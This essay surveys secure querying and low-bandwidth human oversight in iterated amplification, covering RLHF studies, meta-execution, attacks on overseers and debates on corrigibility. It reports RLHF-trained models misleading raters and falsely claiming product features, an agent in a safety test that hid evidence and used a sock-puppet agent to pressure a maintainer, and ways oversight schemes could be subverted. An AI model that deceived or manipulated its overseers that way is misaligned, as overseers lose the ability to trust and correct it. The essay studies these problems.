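# The capability cost of secure querying: can restricted human oversight stay competitive?

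## Why people might be consulted only through small questions

Secure querying is an approach to training AI systems on human judgment in which people answer only small questions, each too simple to contain a trick, a threat or a misleading argument. Other people, or copies of a model, divide a large task into these questions and combine the answers. The approach grew out of the work of Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings. Under that method, raters are sometimes wrong about what they rate, and training steers the system towards the outputs they are wrong about. Secure querying is a response to this weakness, but it may make the system less capable, because someone who sees only fragments of a task cannot use everything they know about it.

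The overseer is the person or group whose judgments train or check an AI system. A query is anything the overseer is asked to answer, including the material shown with it.

### Training on human judgment

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human evaluations of a model's outputs. Paying people to rate every output would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those evaluations. They then train the first model, over many rounds, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

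*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. R\* is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. R^human is the judgment of a rater with limited time. R^train is the score from the reward model, which imitates R^human and inherits its weaknesses. Training directly increases R^train, and improves R\* only to the extent that the two agree.

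The disagreements matter more once training begins. Suppose a rater approves every correct answer and one in fifty wrong answers, the one that happens to sound convincing. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, the rater approves 51 answers, only one of which is wrong. If the model is then trained for approval, its correct answers are already approved, so training can only increase approval by making its wrong answers more convincing. In the limit, the rater approves all 100 answers, and half of them are wrong. The rater is no worse than before, but the low error rate held for ordinary outputs, before outputs were selected for their effect on the rater.

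### Evidence that raters can be misled

Wen and colleagues tested this on people. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Readers had three minutes per answer and students had ten minutes per program. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. The share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote.

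These figures probably overstate the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the training runs had cut the passages very short. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to settle the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they re-ran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer base model and revised prompts, accuracy rose above 70% and the model no longer gamed the reward. They did not repeat the human study.

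Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately kept the passage from the task-specific reward model, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. Both sides accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how far models act on it under ordinary training. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts but kept their other changes, the gaming did not return, but the model learned little beyond guessing. This bears directly on small questions, because it suggests that narrowing what a model and its judge can see may greatly reduce the model's ability even when nobody is misled.

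In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of missing passages by training two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from satisfaction ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the chosen television had the resolution the customer needed. A larger language model played the rater during training, so the experiment shows how the incentive affects a model but gives little evidence of how human raters would have marked it. Afterwards, 200 people each shopped with one of the assistants, rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

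| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

At the moment of rating, which is when ordinary training would have collected their judgment, shoppers liked the two assistants about equally.

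Much the same team then tested whether such a model loses track of the truth or merely stops reporting it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted how often an assistant claimed that a product had the feature the user wanted. Before training for immediate satisfaction, the assistant made this claim in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and 11.8% of cases where its data showed that the feature was missing. After training, the rates were 84.5% and 67.9%. The model's internal estimates, which the team read from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers, had not become less accurate to the same degree. The team concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

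All of these were small models by current standards. With larger systems, the pressure on overseers takes more forms. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own). After enough requests for permission, these people stop looking closely at what they approve. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 about a safety test of an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent had posted malicious code, and a human maintainer stood in its way. It hid the evidence and set up a second agent that posed as a user of the product to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not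 a cure". Better grading should still help for a while. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as believing that it will carry developers through the next few generations of models.

### Amplification and distillation

Improving the raters can only help so much if the system becomes more capable than any rater. Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer along with the model by alternating two steps. Amplification combines many copies of an overseer, or of a model trained on one, into a group more capable than any member. Distillation trains one fast model to reproduce the slow group's answers.

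Suppose a householder asks whether to repair an old boiler or replace it. The overseer has three assistants, each a copy of the same modest model. One estimates that a repair would cost £600 and last three years. Another estimates that a new boiler would cost £3,000 and last fifteen. The third estimates that a new boiler would save £150 of fuel a year. Repair and replacement both come to £200 a year before fuel, so the overseer answers "replace" because of the fuel saving. Answering a question with the help of assistants in this way is called amplification. The developers then collect thousands of questions with the team's answers and train a new model to go straight from question to answer, which is called distillation. In the next round, copies of the new model serve as the assistants. The overseer can then take on a question whose parts are each as hard as the boiler question, such as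 how a town should heat its public buildings.

Each round adds some ability, *a*, through teamwork and loses some, *d*, in the copying, so the model improves only while *a* is larger than *d*. The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by alternating similar steps. A slow search through possible moves found better moves than the program's quick choices, and training on the search results then improved the quick choices.

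Unlike Go, which has rules that settle who won, iterated distillation and amplification has no external standard of success. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, points out that the scheme defines what the overseer would want by repeating the amplification step itself, so everything downstream depends on the overseers staying honest. An attack, meaning an input that makes an overseer stop being honest and helpful, is therefore much worse than an ordinary rating error. Saunders gives as examples a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, and the human equivalent of the doctored images that fool image-recognition software. A corrupted copy of the overseer could pass the attack on to other copies, and using more copies for a task raises the chance that one of them encounters an attack.

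The studies above show people making mistakes when they judge optimised outputs, but none shows a rater being corrupted in this way. The idea that much stronger systems could corrupt raters is a conjecture, and the case for small questions depends on taking it seriously.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

How much may each copy of the overseer read? Saunders found two different pictures in Christiano's writings and gave them names.

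A high-bandwidth overseer may read any input for a set time, between fifteen minutes and a day. The overseer takes requests in ordinary language and reads as much of the material as time allows, including the results of any subtasks given to others. The main requirement is a sincere effort to help. In the boiler case, the overseer reads the householder's letter and all three estimates, and may notice that the householder plans to move next year. Saunders thinks a version of the scheme with this kind of overseer could be built with existing technology, but that it would not stay secure as it grew, because anything a person may freely read may contain an attack.

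A low-bandwidth overseer may see only queries from a small, fixed set, so that somebody can test the set for attacks in advance. The limit applies to both the original request and the answers from subtasks, so the overseer sees only a few words or a patch of an image at a time. The overseer can pass longer material, such as the householder's letter, to other copies without looking at it. One copy might see two numbers and say which is larger, and another might see a short phrase and say whether it mentions a date. No copy reads the whole letter, so they will find the plan to move next year only if the procedure includes a step for finding it.

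Saunders concludes that Christiano means the scheme to use low-bandwidth oversight, and that people who feel reassured by it have often been picturing high-bandwidth oversight. He became "more nervous" about whether it would work. In the restricted version, the designer must work out beforehand how to break tasks into very small pieces while preserving both ability and good intentions. An unrestricted overseer could use common sense to settle at least part of this during the task. The hypothesis that people can do hard thinking in self-contained pieces is called factored cognition, and the research organisation Ought set out to test it.

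### What "competitive" means

Saunders reads Christiano as promising an agent only "as capable as some known unaligned machine learning algorithm", where "unaligned" means trained without any assurance that the result tries to do what its users want. According to Saunders, Christiano does not promise that the agent can solve every problem a human can, that it will never misunderstand a command or cause a catastrophe, or that it will outperform an unaligned rival.

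A safe method is competitive if it produces a system about as capable, at similar cost, as one that developers could have trained without the safety restriction. Because the comparison is between finished systems, a method can be competitive even if its low-bandwidth overseer is very bad at a task that any adult does easily. Competitiveness is also relative to a particular training algorithm. If researchers find a better way to train unaligned systems, a safe method that matched the old way has to be improved to match the new one.

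Christiano sets this standard because of developers' incentives. Developers compete for users and funds, and one who accepts a large handicap for safety loses ground to one who does not. They therefore have reason to drop a safe method that performs much worse, and then it protects nobody. A method that falls short could still be useful, because a weaker system that people can trust might help them with safety research. Saunders suggests that even insecure high-bandwidth oversight could serve as a stopgap, for limited tasks and a limited time, while researchers look for something that scales.

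### Three ways to fall short

Restricting queries can lower accuracy. According to Saunders, Christiano concedes that overseers who see only small pieces of the original text will not translate sentences as well as a person who reads them whole.

Consulting people only through small questions can also add work. A high-bandwidth overseer can read a whole letter at once, whereas a low-bandwidth group may need hundreds of queries to establish the same facts, and more to combine the answers. With distillation, most of this extra work happens during training, and the finished model answers quickly. Whether the approach stays competitive then depends on how much more training developers will tolerate.

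Finally, restricting queries may make some tasks impossible. Saunders offers a test for these. Because the set of permitted queries is finite, one could in principle record the overseer's answer to each query in a table and replace the person with that table. If no number of copies of the table, however arranged, could do a task, then a low-bandwidth overseer cannot do it either. Checking an answer several times or approaching it from several directions can sometimes recover lost accuracy, but it cannot make a task that fails this test possible. The ability to do such a task has to come from somewhere other than the overseer.

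## How small questions are meant to keep the overseer safe

Christiano wants each overseer to be corrigible, which means trying to help the user, staying honest and leaving the user able to correct the system. A group of overseers can go wrong by chance or because someone feeds it an input that makes it go wrong, and he treats these as separate problems. Reliability amplification combines overseers who occasionally fail at random into a group that fails less often. Security amplification combines overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano uses small questions for security because the usual remedy for random failure does not protect against attacks.

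### Why voting does not stop an attack

Christiano's example of a random failure is that he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. If copies fail independently, the others can outvote the bad one. He suggests drawing three copies, letting them talk, and having each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy fails 1% of the time, two or more will fail together about 0.03% of the time. The group therefore fails about thirty times less often than one copy, provided that two honest copies can always recognise a good proposal. Step-by-step voting among language models relies on the same arithmetic.

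A large group needs some correction of this kind. If ten copies share a task, each fails 1% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the task fails almost 10% of the time. But voting takes time the copies could spend on the task, and it works only if the honest copies can agree. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If copies with good answers cannot recognise other good answers, voting cannot reduce the error rate below 1%. The copies also need roughly equal ability, because a much cleverer bad copy could persuade the others.

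An attack removes the independence that voting depends on. An argument that persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the project will probably persuade nine more. If an input corrupts each copy 90% of the time, it corrupts a majority of three 97% of the time, so voting makes the group slightly worse on the inputs an attacker would choose. The group has to avoid showing its members such inputs.

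### Dividing a query until its parts are safe

Suppose every query has a measurable complexity, and a group can answer a complex query by dividing it into simpler ones until they are too simple to divide. Call the complexity of these indivisible queries k₀, and the complexity of the simplest attack on a single overseer kₐ. Christiano hopes kₐ is larger than k₀. If so, the group can keep dividing until every part is simpler than the simplest attack, so no member sees anything dangerous.

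Suppose the simplest attack on a single overseer has a complexity of 60, and dividing a query produces parts that are each at least 5 less complex. An overseer working alone is safe only with queries below 60. A group that divides each query once is safe with queries below 65, because its members see only parts below 60. If the members are themselves groups of this kind, the limit rises to 70. After enough rounds of nesting, the simplest attack on the whole group would be too complex for anyone to find.

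To make this work, Christiano says he would need a procedure for dividing queries and a definition of complexity. He would then have to show that the procedure always produces simpler parts, that the indivisible queries are safe, and that a group behaves corrigibly whenever its members do. He has a partial answer to each, and his answer about groups is the weakest.

### Measuring complexity

Length would be a poor measure, since a long question can be ordinary and a short string of characters can be very strange. Christiano instead measures how likely a query is to come up when nobody means any harm. He imagines picking a query at random, using any strategy that is not actively malicious. He might type random characters, ask about something that happened in his own life, or sort all possible questions into branches and toss a coin at each fork. Half the time he uses a special strategy, in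 which he thinks of a larger query at random and then picks one of the subqueries that would arise in answering it. If μ(Q) is the chance that this whole process produces the query Q, then the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the chance. A query with a 1 in 1 million chance has a complexity of about 20 bits, and one with a 1 in 100 million chance has about 27. In the example above, raising the limit by 5 bits would make the simplest attack 32 times harder to find by random search. Christiano wants this kind of growth because he needs each round to multiply the attacker's work rather than add a fixed amount to it.

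He applies the same measure to sources of queries. If a source produces each query Q with probability η(Q), its complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/μ(Q)) over all queries. This measures how strongly the source selects what it sends. A program that draws 100 million benign queries and shows the overseer only the most persuasive one has applied at most about 27 bits of selection. The measure therefore connects an overseer's safety to the strength of the search directed at them. This kind of search is what causes problems when training optimises outputs for a rater's approval.

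Christiano is sure this is not the right definition and expects somebody to find a better one. He thinks a better definition would be based on how subqueries connect to larger queries, and would require that any small set of subqueries could have come from a much wider set of larger queries.

### When a part is simpler than the whole

The special strategy lets him argue that dividing a query makes it simpler. For example, the subquery "when did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for an event the overseer need not look at, could arise from "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?", or many other queries. Call the subquery Q′ and the larger queries that could lead to it Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose each larger query divides into N subqueries.

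The random process can reach Q′ through Q₁ by using the special strategy (a chance of 1/2), thinking of Q₁ (a chance of μ(Q₁)) and then picking Q′ from its N subqueries (a chance of 1/N). Adding up all the routes gives

μ(Q′) > [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

The inequality is strict because the process might also produce Q′ in other ways. The subquery Q′ is simpler than Q₁ if μ(Q′) > μ(Q₁), which the formula guarantees as long as Q₁ accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the bracketed total.

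In Christiano's example each query has 16 subqueries, so the limit is 1/32. Someone who sees only a subquery should therefore have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the larger query it came from. Since 32 is 2^5, each subquery must discard about five bits of information about the larger query. If 100 equally likely larger queries could lead to Q′, then Q′ is at least 100/32, or about three times, as likely as any one of them, which makes it about 1.6 bits simpler. If only ten could, Q′ is not guaranteed to be simpler.

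The overseer is safer than the formula suggests, for two reasons. Real queries come from varied sources, which in effect increases the number of larger queries behind each subquery. Some subqueries are also so ordinary that the random process would often produce them directly.

The five bits that protect the overseer are also five bits of missing context. Someone asked only for the date of [a] cannot add that the date is disputed in a way that matters for the Great Depression, because they do not know that the Depression is involved. The argument also fails if a subquery contains something distinctive. If an attacker hides a very unusual phrase in a long question and one of the subqueries copies it intact, almost no other question could have produced that subquery, and it may be no simpler than the original. A workable procedure has to break up unusual material instead of passing it along.

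### How many queries people could test

The next step is to show that the simplest queries are safe, which Christiano proposes to do mainly by testing. He imagines the overseer as a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who has been told about every known danger. A tester who generates a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year. Ten testers would produce 2 million a year and need fifty years to reach 100 million random queries.

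Testers who tried to find attacks would find them more often than random sampling would, by a factor that Christiano guesses is between 10 and 1,000. That would cut the fifty years to somewhere between five years and two or three weeks. Each attempt might also produce many queries, and only those that looked like possible attacks would need a proper test. He suggests that dedicated teams could do this work and mix their attempts into the ordinary collection of training data. He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, but he expects that they could strengthen the overseer if they did.

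The factor of 10 to 1,000 is a guess, and whether the plan is practical depends mostly on it. Even a full search would leave some doubt, because a query with a 1 in 100 million chance of being drawn has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 million random draws. Testers who know what earlier attacks looked like may also be poor at imagining new kinds.

Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries (100 million) to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, but he does not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. Testing cannot show that sets near the upper figure are safe, because ten people working a thousand times more efficiently than random sampling would still need around 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰ queries. Allowing sets that large would therefore require a theoretical argument for their safety.

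### How little the overseer would see

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders converts these two numbers into things a person might look at.

| What the overseer sees | Limit with 10⁸ possible inputs | Limit with 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades each | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
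| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

The same number of bits allows more words of typical text than of freely chosen words, because in typical text each word helps to predict the next. Saunders's figures for typical text imply only about 2.6 bits a word, which seems low. At five bits a word, the range would be about 5 to 20 words. On any of these figures, the overseer sees at most a sentence or two and might see only a couple of words.

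At the lower limit, a lookup table that could replace such an overseer would be small enough to build. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 queries a year, 500 people could fill in a table of 100 million answers in about a year. Anyone could inspect the entries, which nobody can do with a person's judgment. But the table would have no memory and could not detect that several harmless-looking queries belonged together. Any such ability would have to come from how the copies are arranged. Saunders thinks this makes philosophical questions especially hard, because the designers would need to understand how people make progress in philosophy well enough to write it down as a vast number of table look-ups.

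Christiano describes the result as an "impoverished overseer", and he accepts that a group of them will lose some abilities that individual people have, such as translating a sentence well. He needs the impoverished overseer to be universal, meaning that large enough groups of copies could still become arbitrarily capable at reasoning. If they could, the table would be a small "core" from which all other reasoning could be built. A large core certainly exists if human reasoning is universal, since one could take every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small one would take a better understanding of intelligence than anyone had when he wrote. If amplification works well, he sees about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core that researchers understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from people.

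Much therefore depends on whether such a core exists. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later tied safety as well as ability to a version of this condition. He argued that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether a tree of people, each consulting copies of themselves, is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If a simpler computation had information that the tree lacked, a system built on it might be able to deceive its overseers.

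### Meta-execution

Meta-execution, Christiano's procedure for dividing queries, lets a group process an input that no member sees whole. Its basic unit is a message, a short text that can contain pointers to other messages or to copies of the overseer. The overseer can pass a pointer to someone else, or ask a question about what it refers to, without seeing the contents.

A copy of the overseer starts with one message in view. It can open a pointer, create a new copy, send a message to another copy and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever consulted it. Messages never change, so a copy asked to sort a list returns a new list and leaves the old one as it was. Copies don't change either, so the group can go back to a copy as it was before it saw a particular question. Christiano chose this design so that a copy needs to know only what reply would be accurate and helpful, without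 keeping track of who else is using the same material.

Suppose the group receives the sentence "Anna is not playing solitaire" and has to say whether the person in it is doing the activity it mentions. The first copy sees only "the string with list of characters [x]". It has other copies find the spaces, and gets back "the sentence with list of words [y]". Five copies each look at one word and answer questions about it. The copy with "not" reports that its word reverses the meaning of what follows, and the copy with "solitaire" reports that its word names a game. From answers like these, the group builds a chain of messages: the sentence asserts that [person] has [property], the property is the absence of [state], and the state is that of doing [activity]. The last copy can answer "no" from this chain alone, without knowing who the person is or what the activity is.

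In real language, some phrases, such as "kick the bucket", do not get their meaning from their separate words. Some copy therefore has to consider whether a phrase is an idiom, which probably requires seeing several words together.

The procedure also needs many steps to do what a reader does at a glance. Christiano's version gives the first copy a budget of, for example, a billion operations. Looking at an object or sending a message uses one operation, and a copy that consults another must give it part of its own budget. A copy that runs out has to reply at once, even if it can only report that it needs more. The system also gets the final answer through small questions. To read a string, it asks for the first character, then for that character's code number, then whether the number is zero, then whether it is odd or even.

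Repeated training is supposed to keep this practical. A model trained on a group that handles sentences word by word can take in whole sentences, and copies of that model can then handle a long message sentence by sentence. The most careful and resource-intensive work happens only on the smallest pieces.

### Three attacks on the procedure

The input to a copy in the middle of this process depends partly on the original input and partly on how the other copies have processed it. An attacker controls the original input, but the copies try to avoid producing anything dangerous to read. Christiano hopes this makes the attacker's job harder, and he tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses.

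One is a magic phrase, such as "not playing solitaire", that makes the overseer fail whenever they see or even think of it. Revealing the letters one by one would not help, since an overseer who had reached "not playing so" might guess the rest. The defence also cannot depend on discovering the phrase first, because it has to work against attackers who are cleverer than the defenders. In the example above, no copy saw or needed to imagine the three words together. The copies can also vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer them into producing a particular unusual phrase. If the phrase occasionally turns up by chance, voting can deal with it. None of this helps if the dangerous words are as common as "one more", but Christiano thinks that in that case the overseer was never secure enough to start with.

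Protecting the overseer through meta-execution is harder when an argument is unreasonably compelling, meaning that it would convince them without giving a good reason. Splitting the argument into words does not protect them, because the group must eventually judge whether it is sound. To do this safely, a copy would have to answer "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" without simply opening all three and relying on intuition. Christiano believes that people can find procedures at least slightly more abstract than a direct appeal to intuition, and that experiments could show whether these work.

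Christiano considers an argument bad if someone who fully understood how it persuaded them would not think it should have. The group can therefore write down the steps by which it was persuaded and have other copies review them. If one step was at fault, the group can divide it further. The reviewers might also be wrong about whether the sequence of steps was convincing, so the group can have their review checked too. The danger is an argument that survives every such review, which Christiano calls a fixed point. If a false argument of this kind exists, adding rounds cannot make attacking the system harder than finding that argument.

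Christiano has trouble imagining a plausible attack that survives every review, and he is not sure that an argument which did so should count as an attack. His difficulty is weak evidence that none exists, because such arguments would come from systems more capable than he is. He thinks it more likely that people will be unable to evaluate arguments abstractly at all and will have to read them directly, which would remove the protection before any such attack mattered.

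The last weakness is a broken intuition. Some questions produce an immediate reaction that the overseer cannot explain or break down further, and a few of those reactions may be badly wrong. Christiano gives the example of someone panicking at a thought experiment about simulations and torture. The group can put the question in many randomly varied forms, look for reasons why intuition might be unreliable here, and treat the reaction as only one piece of evidence. This takes extra queries each time, and it works best against reactions that depend on a particular wording. A prejudice that affects every version of the question equally would pass all these checks. Christiano replies that it is then unclear what grounds anyone would have for calling the reaction a mistake.

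He offered these cases as reasons for optimism, not proofs, and said that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had improved security. He had spent part of a summer trying it in a programming project, which made him more hopeful about the general claims but left him undecided about whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming.

### Honest members, misbehaving group

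The group may still misbehave even if none of its members is ever corrupted. According to Christiano, ideas and habits that spread easily from copy to copy will become common, whether or not they help the user, and some might come to act like agents with aims of their own. He thinks applying the same safeguards to groups as well as individuals would probably solve this, although he finds the problem confusing and lacks the tools to analyse it.

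The other danger comes from dividing the task in a way that looks sensible. Suppose the group asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question is harmless and each answer may be honest, but together they produce a system that pursues an approximate description of the user's values as hard as it can and has no reason to let the user correct it. To avoid this, the person dividing the task needs not only good intentions but also knowledge of which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and Christiano expects that nobody will have that knowledge reliably without theoretical progress.

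Security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human overseer. A model can acquire others while learning to imitate the group during training, and those need separate remedies.

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution "on its own can't work", although he still found the basic approach to security plausible. He did not explain the note, but the likeliest reasons for it appear in *Prize for probable problems*, his 2018 offer of $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He gave $5,000 to Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the scheme, for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces, $2,000 to Saunders for explaining the limits on the overseer, and $3,000 to Eric Langlois, a commenter, for an argument directly against meta-execution.

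Langlois pointed out that copies passing messages in this way can perform any computation a computer can. One pointer could stand for the computer's memory and another for its current position in that memory, while each copy performed a single trivial step. An attacker could then try to write an input that the group would treat as a program and run. Each copy would see only harmless fragments and answer them honestly, but the group would produce the output the attacker chose. In terms of Christiano's list, the plan would fail even if every indivisible query were safe, because a group of corrigible members would not be corrigible.

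The argument does not show that every useful group has this weakness. Langlois argues that it would be hard to avoid because computer systems can often run arbitrary programs even when nobody designed them to. For example, in an attack called return-oriented programming, an intruder who cannot add code to a machine strings together fragments of the code already there. Christiano called the argument an "intuition pump" for why security amplification is probably harder than it looks. In the same discussion, he said an earlier comment from another critic had forced him to lower his goals for security amplification, but he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

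Saunders added a difficulty to Langlois's argument. If designers cannot rule out malicious programs of this kind, they must hope that the group notices them. But a copy that sees only two numbers or a short phrase would struggle to recognise that the whole input is a program, so the restriction that protects each copy may make the group easier to attack.

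## Knowledge that people cannot use in small pieces

People can use much of what they know only when a task reaches them in a familiar form. A native speaker hears at once that a sentence is slightly rude, but often cannot say which words make it so. Knowledge that a person can use but cannot state or inspect is called tacit. Wei Dai argues that small questions prevent people from using much of it, including the knowledge a helper needs to work out what somebody wants. If he is right, restricting queries damages far more than specialised skills such as translation.

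### What a translator cannot take apart

Wei Dai first raised the problem using the example of translation, which Christiano adopted. Suppose someone has learned to translate new French phrases into English by seeing many phrases beside their translations. They can translate a phrase when shown it, but they may have no other access to what they have learned. If so, they cannot list the rules they follow, and nobody can divide the task into parts for them, because they can use the skill only on whole phrases.

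When each copy of an overseer sees only a small piece of a task, the copies can sometimes recover part of what is lost by working as a group. Suppose an English letter to be translated into French contains the sentence "could you send it tomorrow?" French has a familiar and a formal word for "you", and a translator who has read the letter chooses between them from its tone. An overseer who sees only the sentence cannot tell which to use. Other copies could look for particular clues, such as a title before the recipient's name or a nickname at the end, and their answers would often be enough to choose the right word. But the copies find only the clues that somebody thought to ask about. If the translator was responding to something else and cannot name it, nobody knows what question to add.

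### From translating to helping

Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, applies the same reasoning to the work of dividing tasks. His argument has five steps.

1. People can apply some of their knowledge only to whole tasks of the kind they learned it from.
2. Dividing a request into smaller tasks draws on such knowledge, because the person dividing it has to judge what the request means, what its author wants and how to help while leaving the author in control.
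3. When a group splits up the dividing as well, no overseer meets the whole request.
4. The group therefore loses part of what its members know about understanding and helping people, as it loses part of what they know about French.
5. What remains is probably too little for the system to understand requests and stay corrigible.

His evidence that helping people relies on tacit knowledge is introspection. When he tries to be corrigible, he finds that he builds a picture of the user from the available information and his general sense of what people are like, and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for an action that balances the request as given against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He cannot fully inspect his general sense of people, how he builds the picture, or how he judges the balance.

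Ambiguity is especially hard to handle because someone with a shallow grasp of a language often cannot tell that a sentence has two meanings. A group of such readers would not send out a query to settle the meaning, because no member would notice the ambiguity. Wei Dai therefore expects an overly literal overseer, who misreads requests without realising it and has no independent sense of what the user needs. Asking outside people for help raises the same problem, since large questions might corrupt them and small ones would not let them use what they know.

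He concludes that corrigibility cannot be learned safely, "at least not in a way that's clear to me". He is right to hedge, because translation shows that some knowledge works only on whole inputs but doesn't show how much of the knowledge used in helping people is like this.

### The impoverished overseer

Christiano had already accepted this kind of loss for translation and proposed to keep dividing tasks anyway. He thought that after enough rounds, the system might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. His impoverished overseer could answer only the billion most common queries, and even that is ten times the number he felt "pretty safe" about.

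Christiano still needs this overseer to be universal in its reasoning, but not in its knowledge. A group that has never encountered French cannot translate it, however many members it has, and Christiano accepts that individual people will solve some problems that the group cannot. He thinks this may be tolerable if the group can learn to use outside information, because the system can then store what it learns separately from the overseer's own abilities. Universality fails if adding copies to the group stops helping even when the information is available.

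Christiano expects the small core of reasoning to automate the process by which people work towards answers to hard philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational decision is correct, rather than to contain the answers. An explicit core would make amplification easier to analyse, and would probably also make the trained system easier to check. A messy core learned from people would lack those advantages, but could include judgments that nobody knows how to write down. Christiano gives the two kinds even odds on the condition that amplification works well, so those odds don't measure how likely it is that a small core exists.

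This answer accepts most of Wei Dai's argument but rejects the last step. On this view, the group can start with a poor understanding of people as long as it can build a better one as it grows. Wei Dai doubts this would happen early enough. A person has many built-in abilities for understanding a user, while the amplified system has to work out how to model people from a very different starting point. He thinks this might take superhuman speed or intelligence, and that until the system had it, the system would be either dangerous or of little general use.

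Christiano did not accept that a system of roughly human ability would be worse at modelling people. He expected its skill at this to depend mostly on the size of the trained model and what its developers used it for, and much less on how the early rounds of amplification went. Neither man had data on this.

### Whose reasoning the system learns

The restriction also changes what kind of reasoning the system learns. Saunders argues that with a low-bandwidth overseer, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from that explicit procedure, so "AI learns to reason from humans" no longer describes the scheme.

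This removes some of the reasons for optimism about training AI on human judgment. A high-bandwidth overseer has common sense about people's motives and tends to approach problems as other people would, so the resulting system should find solutions that people can follow and should surprise them less. A low-bandwidth group might get the same results by very different means. Christiano thinks a group could classify a picture by settling small claims about its edges and pixels, which is nothing like looking at the picture. Wei Dai remarked that systems with little amplification must have very alien thought processes, and wished that Christiano had published a warning that readers should discard their old intuitions.

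### Intending to help and succeeding at it

In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders proposed distinguishing intent corrigibility, which means that the system does not deliberately pursue bad outcomes, from consequence corrigibility, which means that its actions leave the user in control and also takes skill. Saunders thought the scheme needed a guarantee of good intent even in the worst case. He thought no reasoner with limited resources could give a similar guarantee about consequences, and that only good average performance was claimed for the scheme there.

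He then described the trade-off. If the overseers see more, the system could be generally competent but might come to have bad intentions. If they see very little, its intentions could be sound but it might be too incompetent to keep the user in control. He did not know whether any amount of information in between would make the system competent enough while keeping its intentions sound.

Wei Dai tested the distinction by asking which kind of failure this example is: he asks his AI to make him some money, and it hacks into his bank undetectably, not knowing that this is against his morals.

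Saunders called it a failure of intent. The AI had formed an approximate model of the user's morals and then pursued it too hard, without asking clarifying questions. To avoid this, the AI needs only the general knowledge that pursuing an approximate goal too hard can have bad results, not a perfect model of the user. As an example of a failure of consequences, he imagined a user who does not mind the hacking as long as it does not put him in jail. The AI underestimates the police, and the user is arrested.

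Christiano disagreed and called the bank example a failure of competence. The behaviour would become incorrigible if the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would object. He considered incorrigible behaviour easier to prevent than a mistaken belief about the user's morals, because the system has to actively escape correction. He wanted first to avoid incorrigible behaviour reliably, and then to find out whether this creates a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which corrections keep moving the system towards good outcomes. The system would then need only enough competence to be somewhere in the basin. He thought a competent system could probably avoid hacking the bank, and that the mistake would not be severe enough to push it out of the basin if it did.

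If Christiano is right about the basin, an overly literal overseer is a nuisance that users can correct. Nobody has shown that the basin exists or how large it is, and Wei Dai's objection is most damaging if the basin is small.

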